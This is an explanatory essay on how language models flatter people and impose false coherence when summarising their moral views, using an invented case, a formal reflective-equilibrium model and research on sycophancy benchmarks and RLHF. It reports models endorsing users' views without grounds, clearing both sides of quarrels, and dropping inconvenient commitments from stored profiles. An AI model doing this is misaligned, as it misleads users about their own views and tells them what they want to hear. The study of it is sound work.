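# Flattery and Added Coherence When AI Models Restate a Person's Ethics

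## Two ways a restatement of someone's ethics can go wrong

People describe a quarrel or a regret to a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask it to summarize the values behind what they said. Sometimes the software does this unasked and saves the result for later conversations. A restatement, meaning any summary, paraphrase or profile of what a person has said about their moral views, can contain ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong name. Two other faults are harder to notice. The model may tell the person that their views are good when nothing in the conversation supports that judgment. It may also remove conflicts, doubts and exceptions, making the person's views seem more unified than they are.

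### Ana's example

In an invented example, Ana tells a chatbot that lying to people you love is wrong, and that withholding a diagnosis is a kind of lying. She hid her father's terminal diagnosis from him and thinks she was right to, though she still feels bad about it. She thinks her brother was wrong to hide his debts from the family. The chatbot replies that she holds a thoughtful ethic of compassionate honesty, in which care decides when truth is told.

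Most of what Ana said consists of commitments, which are moral claims that a person accepts. Some are general (lying to people you love is wrong) and some concern a single case (her brother was wrong). Some of them conflict. If lying to people you love is wrong, and withholding a diagnosis is lying, then she wronged her father, but she says she was right. She could resolve the conflict, for example by holding that other duties can outweigh the duty not to lie. That would also explain why she feels bad about doing the right thing, since she still failed to give her father something she owed him. But she has not said this, and she may never have thought it.

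The words "thoughtful" and "compassionate" in the reply are praise, and "compassionate" also expresses the theory. The reply leaves out Ana's brother, her bad feeling, and her claim that withholding a diagnosis is lying. The model has also added the principle that care decides when truth is told, though Ana never mentioned care. A principle here is a general claim offered to explain or unify several commitments. This one resolves Ana's conflict in her favour, because hiding the diagnosis now looks like an application of her honesty rather than a breach of it. Her brother's case is hard to fit with the principle, since he may also have kept quiet out of care, to spare the family worry, but leaving him out hides this difficulty.

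### Validation and imposed coherence

Validation is telling a person that their view, feeling or conduct is right or reasonable, whether or not it is. It comes in several kinds. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, distinguish emotional validation (reassurance and empathy without critique) from moral endorsement (affirming that the person did nothing wrong) and from accepting the person's framing of the question. A model could tell Ana that her grief is understandable without taking any view of what she did, but telling her that she was right needs different support.

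Coherence is the degree to which commitments are consistent with and support one another. Imposed coherence is consistency or unity that appears in a restatement but not in what the person said or holds. If Ana had believed all along that care settles these questions but had not said so, the model would have found her principle rather than invented one, so the coherence would not have been imposed.

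Flattery and added coherence can each occur without the other. Suppose the model had written, "The user holds that concealing things from family is wrong, and regrets having concealed her father's diagnosis." This doesn't endorse what Ana did and, if anything, reflects badly on her. But it makes what she said about her father, her brother and feeling bad consistent, by leaving out her statement that she was right and changing "feels bad" to "regrets". Now suppose the model had written that Ana was a devoted daughter who did the right thing, that she also thinks withholding a diagnosis is lying and lying to people you love is wrong, and that she still feels bad. Nothing supports the endorsement, but she can still see the conflict in her views.

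Research on a related problem in chatbots gives the distinction some support. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) built a test of 500 scenarios in which a simulated user presses a model over ten turns, and had an automated judge score each transcript on two axes. The first concerns unearned agreement and praise. The second, "calibrated validation", concerns whether the model acknowledges the user accurately and respectfully (a narrower use of "validation" than the one here). In their running example, a team lead is angry at a colleague who missed a deadline. Calling the complaint proof of exceptional leadership breaks a rule on the first axis, that praise should match the available grounds, while calling the team lead "traumatized" breaks a rule on the second, against inventing, exaggerating or dismissing what the user described. Pulipaka and colleagues hold that a model can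 fail on either axis independently, and that one that stops flattering may turn cold. Their rule against invention would plausibly catch a principle wrongly attributed to Ana, but they wrote it for feelings and circumstances, and none of their ten rules covers whether a model has made someone's opinions fit together better than they do.

### Error and warranted agreement

If the model writes that Ana hid her *mother's* diagnosis, it has made a factual error that neither flatters her nor makes her views more coherent. Small overreadings are errors of the same kind. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the notes ChatGPT stores about its users, reports that one person asked for bands like Nirvana. ChatGPT stored a note that the user likes Nirvana, which is probably true but goes beyond the request.

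Imposed coherence can get past a check for errors of this sort. A summary of Ana's ethics could consist of two sentences: she thinks lying to people you love is wrong, and she thinks her brother was wrong to hide his debts. Both are accurate, but together they give the impression that she is consistent and has never hidden anything from anyone. So fidelity, how well a restatement matches what the person believes, has to cover conflicts, doubts and strength of conviction as well as the truth of each sentence.

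Agreement is not a fault in itself either. A model's tendency to give users unwarranted agreement, praise or deference is usually called sycophancy. In ordinary English, the word also implies a motive. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects dictionary entries that describe servile or insincere praise, and several add that the flatterer wants something in return. The study started with nine facets of sycophancy, including agreement, uncritical evaluation and obsequiousness, but none of them involves self-interest.

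What remains is to say when agreement is unwarranted. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions, all of them necessary:

- the user gives a cue, such as a belief, an assumption or a picture of themselves;
- the model's response shifts towards that cue;
- the shift costs what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving a premise unexamined, dropping a caveat or omitting relevant alternatives.

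The original reply to Ana meets the test fairly clearly. She said she was right, and the model built a theory on which she was right without examining the conflict. Warmth alone does not meet the test, and neither does warranted agreement, which here would have meant agreeing that her brother was wrong for reasons that would stand up if he told his side. Applying the test still takes judgement. In a pilot with 48 items and three annotators, Li and colleagues measured agreement between the annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.67 for the final label and only 0.46 for whether the user had given a cue at all.

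Ethics makes the judgement harder because there is often no known correct answer. Earlier tests of sycophancy compared a model's answer with a known fact, but Cheng and colleagues point out that most requests for personal advice have no such fact to check against. Some verdicts are still better than others. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) treats confident verdicts on one-sided accounts as a form of sycophancy, as when a model agrees that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. Ana's account is also one-sided. Whether she was right may depend on what her father would have wanted to know, and the model has no information about that.

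### Where models restate people's ethics

Restatements are most familiar from conversations in which somebody wants advice. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, classified about 6% of the conversations in its sample as personal guidance and sorted these into nine domains, including ethics, relationships and spirituality. People in these conversations mostly ask what to do, so the model tends to restate what it has understood before giving advice. Li and colleagues list both reflective paraphrasing and validation among the strategies that make chatbot replies sound empathic, which suggests that the two easily occur together.

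Designers have also built language-model companions for diary writing, such as DiaryMate and JournalAIde, both of which *The Words That Can't Be Shared* (2026) describes as conversational agents. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026), a review of tools for tracking and reflecting on one's feelings, includes one that combines therapy-style dialogue with a summary of each session. A diarist may not show the diary to anyone else, in which case only the diarist can notice what a summary left out.

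The restatement can be the whole purpose of an interview about values. The interviewer in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) was an AI system instructed to explore how an important relationship had shaped a participant's identity, values or perspective. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) went further by using casual chats. Twenty people talked with a chatbot for about a month, and its instructions did not mention values. The researchers then had a model map the topics of each person's chats and fill in a 57-item values questionnaire on the person's behalf, with its reasoning for every item. They showed people the results in long interviews. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and to underestimate how much they valued tradition. Some participants objected that it had fitted itself too closely to whatever they happened to mention. One said that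 somebody who heard only about his or her job would form an impression from the job, which was "just a certain part of my life". Neither complaint is about flattery, and only the second comes close to imposed coherence, because a person looks more consistent when much of their life is left out.

The last example is the user profile, a stored description that the software places in the model's context in later conversations. Dash and colleagues analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users who had donated their data. In 96% of cases they found no explicit request to remember anything. About 52% of entries held psychological content, mostly desires. Only 11% of those contained beliefs, a category that includes values and self-image, so moral views were a small part of the profiles. An automated judge rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased from the user's words and only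 4% as unsupported. But the researchers checked entries one at a time, so a profile of Ana that recorded only her rule about lying would have scored perfectly despite its omissions. ChatGPT's memory has since changed. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that synthesises memory from many past chats and shows users a summary they can correct, though OpenAI warns on its help pages that the summary may omit details the memory can draw on.

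All these tools run on models that go through broadly the same training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, which makes it able to continue text but poor at answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. Then, in preference training, human or automated judges compare responses, and developers adjust the model towards the ones the judges prefer. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable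 answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model, describes the stages in this order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes pre-training followed by fine-tuning towards the values in a written constitution, with paid workers contributing preference judgements. A summary of someone's ethics has no checkable answer, so reinforcement learning on checkable tasks affects it only indirectly, and its manner comes mainly from the example answers and the judges' preferences.

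### Reflective equilibrium

There is nothing wrong with Ana wanting her commitments to fit together. Moral philosophers have a standard method for this, reflective equilibrium, which Nelson Goodman proposed in the 1950s and John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In *Reflective equilibrium*, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe a back and forth in which you start from your commitments, look for principles that would systematise them, and change one or the other where they disagree, until they fit. The name covers both the procedure and the state in which it ends, and some philosophers have built formal models of it.

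Ana could start with the principle the model gave her. It fits what she did for her father, but it may also excuse her brother. She would then have to forgive him or narrow the principle, say to secrets that the other person would have wanted kept. If she narrows it that way, she has to ask whether her father would have wanted this secret kept. If she decides he wouldn't have, she may have to give up her belief that she was right. She could instead end up with a rule against lying that allows exceptions but leaves regret.

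The procedure depends on who makes the changes. In the encyclopedia entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight explains that judgments are views a person holds, while principles are only candidate representations of those views. Even an elegant principle has no influence on the process until the person is persuaded of it. The model's reply looks like a finished equilibrium, with one principle and no conflicts, but Ana has not yet rejected or revised anything.

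The method does allow her to set some judgments aside. Rawls wanted to start from considered judgments, those a person makes when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain or lose, and he was willing to discard hesitant ones. A model could cite this as grounds for dropping Ana's unease. Joseph Raz objected that if the aim is to describe someone's moral capacity, throwing out part of the evidence defeats it. Rawls's test also counts against Ana's judgment that she was right, because that is the judgment in which she has the most at stake.

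Critics doubt that the method justifies much even when a person carries it out properly. Richard Brandt complained, in a line that Brun and colleagues quote, that it seemed to be no more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Its defenders answer partly by widening it to require that the person also consider rival principles and the arguments for them. Giving existing opinions "a philosophical sheen", in Knight's phrase, is not enough. Catherine Elgin thinks initial commitments deserve some presumption in their favour, but she warns that the parts of a view may support one another only through "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations". The reply to Ana disregarded one such consideration, her brother.

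## Measuring how far a restatement departs from the person

One way to measure how far the chatbot's reply has moved from Ana's views is to count the differences, and a formal model of reflective equilibrium makes this possible. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) aims to state the method exactly enough for a computer to run it, because critics had suspected that it was little more than metaphor. The model wasn't designed with chatbots in mind, but it records the person's initial views and compares every later version with them, which is also what anyone checking a restatement needs to do.

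### How the model works

The model begins with a sentence pool, a fixed list of sentences that bear on a topic, together with the negation of each. Five sentences are enough to illustrate Ana's views, though someone else might divide her views differently.

1. Lying to people you love is wrong.
2. Withholding a diagnosis is a kind of lying.
3. Ana was right to hide her father's diagnosis.
4. Ana's brother was wrong to hide his debts.
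5. You owe honesty to people you love, and care decides when to tell them the truth.

Ana said the first four, and the chatbot supplied the fifth.

The pool comes with a fixed set of valid arguments. In Ana's case, sentences 1 and 2 together imply that 3 is false. Sentence 5, the chatbot's principle, implies 1 because it makes honesty a duty, and it implies 3 if we assume that she hid the diagnosis out of care. No argument involves sentence 4, since Ana hasn't said whether hiding debts counts as lying and nobody knows why her brother did it. On that assumption about Ana's motive, 5 implies both 1 and 3, which can't both be true if 2 is. The chatbot's principle therefore implies that withholding a diagnosis is not lying, which contradicts what Ana said, and the reply didn't mention this.

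A person's commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts, and C0 is the set she starts with. In the formal model, she can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments can contradict each other in less obvious ways. A theory, T, is a set of principles drawn from the same pool of sentences. Any sentence can serve as a principle, even one about a single case, but the theory has to be fully consistent. Its content is everything that follows from its principles, including the principles themselves.

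Each pairing of commitments and theory then gets three scores. Each score has a maximum of 1 and is calculated by squaring the shortfall, so the first mismatch lowers it only a little and later ones lower it more. In the formulas, n is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting their negations. For Ana, n is 5.

- Account(C,T) = 1 − (d/n)². To find d, add 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every sentence that the theory implies but on which the person has no view.
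- Systematicity(T) = 1 − ((p − 1)/m)², where p is the number of principles and m the number of sentences in the theory's content. An empty theory scores 0.
- Faithfulness(C|C0) = 1 − (k/n)², where k is the number of initial commitments that the person has since dropped or reversed.

A weighted sum combines them:

Z(C,T|C0) = αA·Account(C,T) + αS·Systematicity(T) + αF·Faithfulness(C|C0)

The weights can't be negative, and they add up to one. Beisbart and colleagues set αA at 0.35, αS at 0.55 and αF at 0.10 in their worked examples, so respect for the starting point gets a tenth of the total weight. Baumberger and Brun informally describe a similar tension between a "conservative" pull from the commitments a person brings and a "progressive" pull from the goals of the inquiry.

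The procedure alternates between two steps. The first holds the commitments fixed and selects the theory that gives the highest Z. The second holds that theory fixed and selects the commitments that give the highest Z. If several options tie, the model keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. The procedure stops at a fixed point, a state that neither step changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that it always stops. Every change raises Z, so the procedure never returns to an earlier state, and a finite pool allows only finitely many states.

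A fixed point usually has the highest possible score, but not always, because each step searches while holding half of the state fixed. In runs from 500 random starting points on a pool of seven sentences, 95% of the fixed points had the highest possible score. With randomly varied weights, 88% did.

### Ana's score

With the published weights, the procedure takes four steps to deal with Ana.

| Step | Commitments | Principles | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
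|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a theory for Ana's own claims | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5 | 0.932 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| 2. Revise the commitments | 1, not 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.974 |
| 3. Revise the theory | 1, not 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.982 |
| 4. Revise the commitments | 1, not 2, 3, 5 | 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.840 | 0.984 |

The first theory consists of the chatbot's principle and sentence 4, which has to be a separate principle because nothing else implies it. The second step replaces Ana's claim about withholding with its opposite to fit the theory. The third removes sentence 4 from the theory, because keeping a second principle lowers weighted systematicity by 0.022, whereas leaving her view of her brother unexplained lowers weighted account by only 0.014. The fourth step deletes that view because it no longer has any support.

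The last row is the chatbot's reply with its implications written out, and no other combination of these sentences scores higher. Something similar happens in one of the published examples, where a sentence starts as a principle in the first theory, stops being a principle in the third step, and is dropped from the commitments in the fourth. Beisbart and colleagues observe that initial commitments with few connections to the rest typically drop out, and they consider this a plausible feature of the method. Here the commitment with few connections is the one about the brother, whose case is the best reason to doubt the principle.

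Chatbots don't run this calculation, but it shows that a preference for simple theories that fit is enough to produce a reply like the one Ana got, without any wish to please her.

Changing the weights can change which version scores higher. Compared with Ana's own claims in the first row of the table, the tidy version scores 0.068 higher on account and 0.04 higher on systematicity, but 0.16 lower on faithfulness. Its total is therefore higher whenever 0.068αA + 0.04αS is greater than 0.16αF. If account and systematicity keep their published ratio, the tidy version loses its lead once faithfulness has a weight of about 0.24. With weights of 0.2 for account, 0.3 for systematicity and 0.5 for faithfulness, Ana's own claims score 0.974 and the tidy version 0.920.

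At the other extreme, giving faithfulness no weight leads to absurd results. *Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel 2023), a doctoral thesis on the model, proves that every best state then consists of a single principle and whatever follows from it, and that principle can be any consistent sentence. "Ana's brother was not wrong to hide his debts" would score a perfect 1 as a complete statement of Ana's ethics, though she believes the reverse. This is partly due to a flaw in the systematicity measure, which gives every one-principle theory full marks however little it implies. Freivogel points out this flaw, but also takes the result as a reason to keep some weight on faithfulness.

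### Which principles are in the pool

The scores depend at least as much on which sentences are in the pool as on the weights. Suppose the pool had a sixth sentence, "Hiding anything important from your family is lying, and lying to them is wrong." This implies sentences 1, 2 and 4, and that 3 is false. As a theory, it keeps three of Ana's four claims, while the chatbot's principle keeps two. With the published weights, it scores 0.997, compared with 0.989 for the chatbot's principle, and it scores higher at any weight on faithfulness above zero. The procedure would choose it in the first step and then conclude that Ana wronged her father.

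This helps to separate flattery from imposed coherence. Looking for one principle that covers everything would have made Ana's views tidier whichever principle the chatbot chose, and reporting the result as what she believes would be imposed coherence. Flattery can enter through the choice of which principles to consider. The chatbot offered one that excuses Ana, although a sterner one would have fitted more of what she said. Someone who sees only the finished summary can't tell that there was an alternative.

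Small changes to the arguments can also change the summary. If Ana had added that hiding debts is also lying, sentence 1 would imply sentence 4, and her brother would have stayed in the summary even with the chatbot's principle. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a technical report that tested four variants of the model on a larger scale, concludes that their behaviour depends so heavily on the setup that no general verdict on them is possible.

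No one could run the original procedure on a person's whole ethics, either. The technical report's *Summary* cites a philosophical article on trolley problems whose reconstruction needed 25 sentences. With that many sentences, each revision of the commitments would mean choosing among roughly 850 billion candidates. For restatements, the model is most useful for distinguishing things that a fluent paragraph blurs.

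### Contradictions are allowed

One of those things is the difference between commitments and theory. Ana's first three sentences can't all be true, but in the model they still count as her commitments. Only theories have to be consistent, so the format used for a coherent person can also describe an incoherent one exactly. A summariser that resolves Ana's conflict before writing anything down has recorded a theory as if it were her commitments.

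The allowance does not extend to accepting a sentence together with its negation. If Ana said on Monday that she was right and on Thursday that she was wrong, the model would have to leave one of these out. It also treats all commitments as equally firm. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that a real person holds some views more firmly than others and would use this in deciding what to give up, but they left it out to keep the number of adjustable settings low. The model therefore cannot record that Ana is less sure about her father than about her brother, and it cannot represent her feeling bad.

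### New commitments cost nothing

The other useful distinction is between revising one's views and reporting them. Reflective equilibrium is a method of revision, and if it does its job, Knight notes, "our initial judgments may be transformed". The faithfulness measure suits revision because it counts the initial commitments someone has lost and ignores the ones she has gained, on the reasoning that there is nothing wrong with going beyond where you started. If Ana thought it over and came to accept that care decides when to tell the truth, she would have learned something about her own view, and it would be odd to lower her score for it.

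The same addition is an error in a report. Adding the chatbot's principle to Ana's commitments in the first row of the table, while leaving her four claims as they are, keeps faithfulness at 1. It raises account from 0.932 to 0.960, because she now accepts something that the theory implies, and raises Z from 0.954 to 0.964. A table in Freivogel's thesis shows that, in general, adding a missing sentence that the theory implies reduces the penalty under account and adds none under faithfulness.

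Even with more weight on faithfulness, using weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the highest-scoring state still attributes to Ana the principle she never mentioned. It keeps her four claims, including the contradiction, and scores 0.980.

### A measure for reports

A measure of fidelity must count additions as departures too. A suitable starting point is the distance that *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) uses to compare two people's views. It adds 1 for each sentence on which only one of them has a view and 2 for each sentence on which they contradict each other, then divides the total by 2n.

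Extending this to certainty takes one more step. Give each sentence a number from −1 (the person is certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true), with 0 for no view. Let pᵢ be the number for what the person holds about sentence i, and rᵢ the number for what the restatement says she holds. Then:

Fidelity = 1 − (the sum of |pᵢ − rᵢ| over all sentences) / 2n

When everyone is fully certain of everything, this measure gives the same penalties as Freivogel's distance, which are 1 for an addition or an omission and 2 for a reversal. If the restatement keeps a view but makes it firmer or weaker, the penalty is the size of the change.

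Suppose Ana says she is 0.6 certain that she was right and fully certain of her other three claims. The tidy version then has one reversal (withholding is not lying), one omission (her brother), one addition (the care principle) and a certainty raised from 0.6 to 1. These departures add up to 4.4 out of a possible 10, so its fidelity is 0.56, compared with a faithfulness of 0.84 in the original model. A plain list of her four claims that mentions her doubt about the third scores 1, even though the claims contradict one another.

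The chatbot's actual wording gets a slightly higher fidelity score, 0.66, if only explicit claims are scored. It doesn't include the claim that withholding isn't lying, so the scorer would record an omission there instead of a reversal. A scorer could count either a restatement's explicit claims or its implications, and the two should probably be kept as separate figures.

A single total can mislead in other ways. The two-sentence summary from earlier says only that Ana thinks lying to people you love is wrong and that her brother was wrong. It omits two claims and gets 0.84, far better than the tidy version, even though it leaves out her conflict entirely. Anyone using the measure would need to check separately whether the restatement keeps each contradiction in the person's views. The total also rises if someone pads the pool with sentences that neither Ana nor the chatbot touched. And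 0 represents both a question she has never considered and one on which she is evenly torn, although the second is worth reporting. It would be safer to publish the four counts next to the total, or instead of it. Using the counts on real summaries also requires someone to decide what the person believes, which is a problem for practical tests.

### Is reflective equilibrium too conservative?

Philosophers who criticize reflective equilibrium mostly worry that it changes a person's views too little, which is the opposite of Ana's concern. Peter Singer argued this in 1974, and Brandt later complained that the method reshuffles prejudices.

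Freivogel tested this complaint by simulation in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, comparing the formal model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One, "streamlining", finds a minimal set of axioms for the initial commitments and then fits the commitments to what those axioms imply. The other keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one of them at random. Freivogel ran 11,250 setups, combining 225 sets of arguments with 25 sets of initial commitments and two choices of weights, and measured how far the commitments moved from their starting point, whether inconsistencies remained, and how simple the resulting views were.

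The outcome depended on the weights. Under one choice, the model did worse than the conservative procedures on the first two tests and about as well on simplicity. Under the other, it did better on all three. The weightings that did well gave a lot of weight to account and systematicity, and Freivogel concludes that emphasizing these may help to answer the objection. The technical report's *Summary* gives a similar result for consistency, with all four variants of the model behaving well when account has more weight than faithfulness. These results come from small pools of random sentences without content, so we can learn little from them about how much a real person would or should change. They do show that the model can move people a long way from where they began, and under which settings.

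Heavy weights on account and systematicity are wrong for a summariser. In the simulations, moving far from the initial commitments and removing contradictions both count in the model's favour. In a report of what Ana thinks, both would be failures. The argument for heavy weights is that her starting views may be confused or prejudiced and that she would do well to improve them. That may be right, and it is fair to ask whether a clearer statement would serve her better, but a reason for Ana to change her mind doesn't justify reporting that she has changed it.

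Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself fixes the weights, whether the weights depend on the topic, or whether each person is free to set their own. A language model that tidies someone's views in effect applies its own weights. Users aren't told this, and there is probably no stable setting they could look up.

Even with the weights fixed, a starting point may lead to several end states. In Freivogel's study of convergence, 13,621 of 26,000 simulated starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, meaning a best-scoring state in which the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else. Nearly a quarter of these (3,181) led to more than one. Freivogel expects realistic cases, with many more sentences, to produce more ties. In Ana's example, two versions share the highest score if faithfulness has a weight of 0.2 and the other two weights keep their published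 ratio. One version keeps her view of her brother and reverses her claim about withholding, while the other keeps the claim and drops her view of him. For Ana, the choice between them might be about whether she can go on blaming him.

If Ana revises her ethics herself, she knows what she gave up and can take it back. A chatbot can help by offering its principle as a proposal. It could tell her that the principle would make sense of what she did for her father, but that she would have to stop calling that lying, and that the principle doesn't explain why her brother was wrong. Ana might accept that, or she might decide that she would have to give up too much.

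A silent revision is harder to undo, especially if the software saves it to a user profile. Faithfulness compares the current commitments with the initial ones, so it can measure a loss only while the initial ones are still on record. If the next conversation starts from the saved version, the tidy commitments become C0, and account, systematicity and faithfulness all equal 1. Freivogel proves that a state with a perfect score is a best state under every choice of weights, so adding the brother back could not raise the score, however heavily faithfulness was weighted.

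## Why models endorse the moral views they are given

A preference for simple theories doesn't explain why the chatbot chose a principle that excuses Ana. It may side with whoever is typing. A quick check is to have Ana's brother describe his debts to the same chatbot and see whether it calls him thoughtful too.

### Both sides of a quarrel

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on a large scale in *ELEPHANT*, using 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. Readers had cleared the writer in every post. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, retell each story from the other person's side, then gave both versions to the model under test, which could answer only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole). In one post, a daughter has refused to help her mother after the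 mother called her young and stupid. In the retelling, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. Gemini blamed the mother both times. GPT-4o told each of them that she was not at fault.

A model's moral score is the share of pairs in which it clears both people of blame. The average across 11 models was 48%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each scored 15%, GPT-5 22%, GPT-4o 40% and Llama-3-8B 68%. The tests ran between March and September 2025, so these figures describe an earlier generation of models.

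The pairing addresses the objection that a model may just have different moral standards from Reddit's, because a model with unusual but consistent standards would still blame one of the two people. Clearing both doesn't prove flattery, though, because the forced choice leaves out the verdict that nobody was at fault, which the forum allows. The two accounts also differ, and if the mother's plays down how hurtful she was, a model that judges each account only on its contents could reasonably clear her. It would still be giving a confident verdict on a one-sided account, which Anthropic counts as sycophancy.

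The benchmark also scores longer replies for emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. Pulipaka and colleagues object that these scores count warmth as sycophancy. They wrote deliberately cold replies that passed on all three measures, but most of those replies failed the researchers' own test of whether a reply acknowledges the user properly. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the paired test, because its three-letter answers are too short to express warmth.

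Newer scores vary too much with the setup for any one of them to replace the 48%. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,000 of the pairs, both through the programming interface that researchers normally use and through the chat website that the public uses. DeepSeek cleared both people in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface and in 43% on the website. Across the benchmark's four scores, though, the models generally gave more sycophantic replies on the websites, perhaps because companies instruct their consumer products to be warm and supportive. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used all 1,591 pairs and varied the persona assigned to the assistant. The baseline cleared both people in 25% of pairs, an "objective" persona in 19% and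 a strongly sycophantic one in 63%.

Models that tell each side of a quarrel it is not at fault will still not agree with just anything. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then showed them arguments for other positions on the scale. When the argued position was one or two steps away, a model's answer typically moved 30 to 50% of the distance. At four steps or more, it moved 7 to 24%. On factual questions, three of the four models compared showed no clear effect of distance, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not move at all. Many people would defend keeping a dying man's diagnosis from him, so Ana's view is probably close enough to most models' own answers that they agree easily.

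### The usual explanation

Most researchers have blamed preference training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) cite early evidence from Sharma and colleagues, who found in 2023 that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Cheng and colleagues later examined advice questions from three preference datasets and found emotional validation in 38% of the preferred responses and 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred and rejected responses did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing. These gaps are small, and it isn't obvious how they could produce models that tell both sides of so many quarrels that they are not at fault.

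Shapira and colleagues show how training could enlarge them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training, a second model called the reward model learns to score responses so that the scores predict the raters' choices. In the usual version, the chance that response y beats response y′ depends on the difference between their rewards, r(y) and r(y′):

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

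Equal rewards mean an even chance. A response whose reward is higher by 0.5 wins about 62% of the time.

Training then moves the language model towards high-reward responses, with a penalty for straying from its starting behaviour. If this works perfectly, the result has a known form:

new probability = old probability × exp(βr) / Z

β sets how strongly training favors responses with higher r. Z is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

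The main theorem follows quickly. Let A be 1 for a response that agrees with the user and 0 for one that doesn't, and write E for an average over the starting model's responses. The old rate of agreement is E[A] and the new rate is E[A·exp(βr)]/Z. Since Z is itself E[exp(βr)], subtracting one from the other gives

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average weight, exp(βr), than the others.

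Suppose a model agrees with the user 40% of the time and corrects the user 60% of the time. Agreement earns a reward of 1, correction earns 0.5, and β is 1. The weights are exp(1) = 2.718 and exp(0.5) = 1.649, so Z is 0.4 × 2.718 + 0.6 × 1.649 = 2.077. The new share of agreement is 0.4 × 2.718 / 2.077, or about 52%. The theorem gives the same answer. With two kinds of response, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.718 − 1.649) = 0.257, and dividing by Z gives a rise of 0.124.

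Raters who favour agreement 62% of the time can move a model from 40% agreement to 52% when β is 1. Harder training raises agreement further, to 64% when β is 2 and 83% when β is 4. A model that starts at 5% agreement changes much less, reaching only 8% when β is 1.

Average rewards can mislead here, because the exponential gives extra weight to rare responses with very high rewards. If we change the example so that one agreeing response in ten earns 3 and the other nine earn nothing, agreement earns 0.3 on average, less than correction. Gentle training (β = 0.1) then lowers agreement slightly, from 40% to 39.6%, but training at β = 1 raises it to 54%. A response that offers an elegant theory on which the user was right all along might be one of these rare high-reward responses, though this is a guess.

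The bias in this account is a preference for whatever view the user has expressed. Raters who have it would reward responses that clear the daughter or the mother of blame, depending on which of them is writing. A reward model could learn to favour either writer from the same data, and the paired test would detect the result.

However, Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, and many moral views have no agreed truth value. The theorem doesn't depend on that definition, since it holds for any bounded feature of a response, including "tells the user she was right". We can therefore use it to predict that such replies will become more common, but not to determine whether that is a mistake.

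Their experiments also used factual questions, where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they collected 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, so correcting the user scored higher on most of them. When they repeatedly picked the highest-scoring of several responses, agreement increased on the questions where it had earned the higher reward and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. Ana's question has no accepted answer for raters to reward, so a preference for agreement may have more effect. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase.

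### Which training stage is responsible

If preference training were the main cause, models should become sycophantic at that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this on three small models whose developers have released a copy from each training stage: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). It used the scores for longer replies from *ELEPHANT*, a test of agreement with users' opinions, and a test of whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure.

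In all nine combinations of model and test, the supervised fine-tuned copy scored at least 92% as high as the model did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increases in the *ELEPHANT* scores came before preference training. Tülu 3, for example, rose from 47.5% to 74.5% during supervised fine-tuning and then fell to 73.7%. Part of such an increase may only be the model learning an assistant's manners, if Pulipaka and colleagues are right about what these scores measure.

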